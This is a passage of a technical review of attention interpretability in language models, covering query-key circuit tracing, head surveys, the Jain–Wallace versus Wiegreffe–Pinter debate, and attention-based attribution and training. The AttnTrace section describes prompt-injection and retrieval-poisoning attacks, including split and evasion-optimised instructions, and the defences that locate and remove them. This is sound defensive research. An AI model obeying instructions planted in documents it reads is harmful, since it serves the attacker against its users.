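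The feature method, too, leaves part of attention unexplained. It splits an attention score into contributions from features, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. The feature dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, which leaves error terms. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, but error terms kept them from tracing how the model had computed that feature.

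### Signals that heads write and read

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the information that causes a head to attend from one position to another. Their method takes its directions from the attention head itself rather than from a trained dictionary. They search for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing in those directions.

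The directions come from the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Applied to $W$, it gives

$$x_i W x_j^\top = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k \,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each $k$ is a possible channel. It contributes to the score when the query position has content along $u_k$ and the key position has content along $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ scales the contribution. Since each hidden state is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score can also be split by component.

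The softmax doesn't split in this way. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, replaces it with "relative attention", a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. Relative attention is linear and is positive whenever a position gets more than an equal share of the weight. But it is only a proxy for the weight, and using it led the method to include components that made little difference.

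Franco, Rohr and colleagues corrected this in ACC++, a successor described in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). ACC++ treats each pair of a component and a channel as a possible signal and estimates how much each signal affects the true attention weight. It then removes the signals in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that wrote the signals produces a graph for a single prompt. The table compares the average graphs on the name-completion task. The last column gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that passed a statistical test.

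| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ | Signals with a valid description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The test was lenient because a description passed if a language model accepted it reliably more often for text where the signal was strong than for random text. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in the largest model failed.

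ACC++ also revised the account of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had focused on the name movers' queries because they thought the correct name came too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Franco and colleagues found that how much the key contains depends on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head wrote a matching signal at the last position. One of the name movers then attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched.

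When the answer was the first name, the same name mover relied on different signals. The language model described these as more general cues about sentence structure. A large weight on the correct name can therefore have different causes in two sentences that differ only in word order. In Pythia-160M, the signals varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

The descriptions are suggestive at best, since a language model both wrote and judged them. The tracing also stops at feed-forward sublayers, so if one of these wrote the signal, ACC++ identifies the sublayer but not the earlier information that caused it to write that signal.

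### Comparing keys that differ in one respect

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature they already suspect and ask how much of a head's attention it explains. They collect many queries $q$, each with one key $k^+$ that matches it on that feature and one key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

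$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^-]$$

where $q^\top k$ is the table of all products between a component of the query and a component of the key. Anything unrelated to the feature should cancel on average. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the number of dimensions the feature occupies, and where they lie in the queries and keys.

In small heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the features. When it didn't, the features overlapped and the estimates were wrong.

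They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, the prompt stated which box held each of nine items, for example "the jam is in box Z", and then asked which box contained the jam. In Llama, heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the correct label used two features. One was the item-box pair's position in the list, which occupied two or three dimensions, and the other was the item's identity, which usually occupied nine or ten.

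The second feature is a clear case of context mixing. The head attends to "Z" partly because the key at "Z" contains information about jam, which can only have come from another position. The query at the end of the prompt must have received the same information from the question.

To test both features, Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of the keys that encode them between the right label and another one. Swapping one feature moved some of the attention to the other label, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. In a separate task, where heads picked out items of a requested category such as fruit, swapping the category information also moved only part of the attention, so the heads must also use something else. The method can measure how much of a score remains unexplained, but it can't identify what the unexplained part consists of, because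 researchers must specify each feature in advance.

### How common the mechanisms are

A successful intervention on a traced circuit shows that a mechanism exists in a given model and how it works on a given type of text. But measuring how much of the model's attention works that way requires surveying many heads on ordinary text.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) includes such a survey, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. One question was whether heads that continue repeated patterns respond to longer repeats. For example, if the current text ends in "to the", an earlier "river" follows a one-token match in "from the river" and a two-token match in "to the river".

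| Length of the match before a position | Attention relative to the head's average at that distance |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 |
| 3 or more tokens | 4.6 |

A position after a two-token match therefore received more than twice as much attention as one after a one-token match. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least one and a half times as strongly to longer ones. In one head, attention rose from 21 times the average to 176 times.

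If heads detect these matches directly, most of the information they compare must have come from other positions. The key at "river" has to contain both "to" and "the", and the query at the second "the" has to contain the "to" before it. Of these four tokens, only the second "the" is already at the position where it is used. But Oskin measured only where attention went and didn't disable any heads. Longer repeats may also occur in passages that are similar in other ways, so the figures don't prove that the matching tokens themselves caused the attention.

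The survey also found that, leaving out attention sinks, only 1.7% of attention went to the token an induction head looks for, the one that followed the current token's most recent earlier occurrence. Most heads performed several operations, and the median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its attention. A small share of attention can still have a large effect on the output, but induction explains little of the attention in a typical map.

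Other work suggests that single heads are the wrong unit for a full explanation. Luger and colleagues found that a head previously studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text also connected the two parts of years such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. Conversely, a single operation can involve several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the attention layers of an 18-layer model using simple features. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate.

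Two models can produce the same behaviour through different circuits. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces GPT-2's attention sink to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward sublayer's effect on the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Yet models that lack any one of these parts still develop attention sinks.

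## Raw attention in practical use

Some recent tools use raw attention weights to find which parts of a prompt led to an answer, and do better than methods that take many times longer to run. Their success seems to conflict with the evidence that individual weights are unreliable. The debate over whether attention explains anything began earlier, with simpler models.

### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied models that processed text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes information from word to word in both directions. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states into one vector, which the model used to compute its answer. The dispute was therefore not about mixing across transformer layers.

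Jain and Wallace considered attention an explanation of a prediction only if the words with large weights were responsible for it. In that case, they expected the weights to agree with other measures of importance, and different weights to produce a different prediction.

They first compared the weights with gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations (Kendall's τ) for the LSTM and for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. Each range covers the values for the two possible answers.

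| Task | Words processed separately | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.67–0.68 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.75–0.79 | 0.07–0.21 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.75 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.68 | −0.02 |

This comparison does concern mixing, although a recurrent network does the mixing here. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients. Apart from a factor that is the same for every word, the gradient for word $t$ is then

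$$\sum_s a_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

where $a_s$ is the weight on position $s$, $h_s$ is its hidden state and $\theta$ holds the output weights. If the model processes words separately, only the term with $s = t$ remains, and the gradient contains the word's own attention weight as a factor. In the LSTM, word $t$ also affects the hidden states at other positions, so its gradient includes their weights too. Some of the agreement in the simpler model is therefore built into the calculation. But attention also agreed better with the effect of removing a word in that model, by about 0.375 on average, and that measure has no such built-in link.

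Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, and a very different set of weights, which favoured "was", gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights for these records often changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

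Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights are bound to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. A plausible explanation makes sense of a decision to a person but need not be faithful, and they thought alternative explanations were a problem only for claims of faithfulness.

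Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested models with equal weights on all words. These did almost as well on two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks as uninformative about attention. To see how much the weights vary anyway, they retrained the models with different random seeds, and the weights varied a lot for records without diabetes. They also trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights usually differed less than Jain and Wallace had found for a similar change in the predictions.

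In the remaining test, they gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
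| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three tasks and came within 0.001 of the best on the fourth. This is good evidence that the weights pick out words relevant to the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words at those positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their imitating models are a reason for caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later researchers have argued that whether attention is a faithful explanation depends heavily on the task.

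### Finding the passage behind an answer

Attackers can hide instructions in a document to make a language model that reads it produce the output they want. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find the passages responsible. It runs a model on the context together with the suspicious output, averages the attention from the output tokens to each context token over all heads and layers, and scores each passage based on its tokens' averages.

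The table compares this method with others on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the attacker inserted an instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In the other, the attacker added five texts with false information to a database that the model searched. Precision is the share of the five highest-ranked passages that the attacker had planted, and the times are for the first test.

| Method | Hidden instructions | False information | Seconds |
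|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.27 | 192 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2 |
| AT2 (learned weights for heads) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Keep only one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM (combines several ablation methods) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 404 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.97 | 9 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 22 |

Attention did better here than the simplest ablation, which underestimates the influence of passages that duplicate each other. RAGOrigin, which scores each passage independently, was as accurate as AttnTrace and faster. But when the attacker split an instruction into four pieces that worked only together, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the planted passages and RAGOrigin found 28% to 37%.

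AttnTrace needed two corrections to the plain average to reach this accuracy. One was to average only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the sentence at these tokens, but they did not test this.

The other correction addresses competition between passages. If $m$ relevant tokens have attention scores that differ by at most $\Delta$ before the softmax, none can receive a weight above

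$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

Attention weights sum to 1, so five tokens with equal scores can get at most 20% each, even if any one of them would have been enough for the output. AttnTrace reduces this splitting by scoring 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averaging the results. If five passages were planted, a sample contains two of them on average.

Removing the passages that AttnTrace ranked highest also stopped the attacks. In a test with three copies of the instruction, the success rate fell from 77% to 1%. Wang and colleagues then tried to optimise a hidden instruction to work while receiving little attention, but could not make it evade the method. This is strong evidence that attention can locate planted passages. These attacks may be an easy case, though, because the hidden instructions contained the answer that the model repeated. A text search for that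 answer would probably have found many of them.

### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, one of the methods in the table, learns how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, calculate the score of a token or passage $s$ as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that $s$ receives from the answer in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the learned coefficient of that head. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples. For each example, they removed random halves of the tokens 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. The coefficients were then adjusted to predict these changes.

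Some attention heads are much more useful than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest of a football player's three field goals. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances, "27", "21" and "25", while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Plain averaging counts all of these heads equally, and it was quite inaccurate for this model.

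On new texts, AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every text, yet took less than half as long as running the model once. The coefficients also worked on types of text they had not been fitted on. But in the *AttnTrace* comparison, AT2 did worse than plain averaging at finding false information, perhaps because which heads are most useful depends on the task.

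The ablations hid the chosen tokens from every position in every head and layer, so they measured total influence. AT2's success is evidence that attention from the answer can predict total influence once each head has a suitable coefficient. A large coefficient does not mean the head itself carried this influence.

### Attention as token weights in training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use attention to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Standard DPO counts every token equally. In their version, AttentionPO, the model first reads both responses and names the better one. The attention from that verdict to each token determines how much the token counts in training.

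They averaged the attention over all heads of the last layer, and over two runs with the responses in opposite orders. They also reset the weight of each response's first token to an average value, because that token was an attention sink. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of times a judge model preferred LLaMA's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the MT-Bench score is out of 10.

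| Token weights | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (standard DPO) | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Last-layer attention | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Attention rollout | 54.8 | 6.71 | 48.2 |
| Ratings written by the model | 58.0 | 6.89 | 61.4 |

Last-layer attention beat rollout on all three benchmarks, though it did slightly worse than equal weights on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues also tried single layers at five depths. The last of the 32 layers worked best and the first also did well, while the middle layers did worse. The researchers suggest that rollout did poorly because it includes the middle layers. Rollout's drift towards early tokens may also have contributed.

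If mixing alone determined how useful a layer's weights are, the first layer should have been best and the last among the worst. The first layer did do well, but so did the last. One possible reason is that attention in the last layer is closest to the verdict and so reflects what matters for comparing the responses. Mixing might even help, if the positions that receive the most attention hold summaries of whole phrases. Huang and colleagues did not explain the pattern or test either idea.

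The result is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because the benchmarks measure the quality of the trained model, not whether the weights identify the tokens behind the verdict. Training might benefit just from emphasising certain kinds of words. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No" and parts of negations such as "doesn". Shuffling the weights among a response's tokens before training would help separate these possibilities.

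### Why ambiguous weights can still be useful

Scoring whole passages removes the errors caused by mixing within a passage. In the earlier three-token example, the attention map gives A far too little weight and B far too much. But if A and B belong to the same passage, their combined weight is 95%, which is the passage's true share, because the information that moved from A to B stayed in the passage. Only mixing between passages would make the passage's score wrong, and Brunner and colleagues found that most mixing in BERT was between nearby tokens.

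This explanation fits the results of *AttnTrace*, but none of the three studies measured how much information crossed passage boundaries. Some results suggest that large passages aren't essential. *AttnTrace* also scored single sentences, and removing the five highest-ranked ones reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%, compared with 1% for 100-word passages. AT2 worked with individual tokens, although its coefficients were fitted to ablations and may have corrected for some of the mixing.

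Averaging over heads, layers and output tokens can also cancel errors that differ from head to head, but not errors that many heads share, such as large weights on attention sinks. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Plain averaging failed in Phi-3.5-mini, and both AttnTrace and AT2 improved on it by treating some tokens or heads as more important than others. AttnTrace became more accurate with more random samples, up to a point, as expected if averaging reduces noise. However, that gain came from averaging over different contexts, not over heads.

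Finally, a ranking can be useful even if its scores are far from the true amounts of influence. AttnTrace only has to rank a few planted passages above the rest. Wang and colleagues also used it on outputs from models whose attention weights are not public, by running Llama-3.1-8B on the same context and output. AttnTrace found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's outputs, compared with 93% for Llama's own. The scores for GPT-5 come from Llama's attention, so they can't measure direct influence inside GPT-5.
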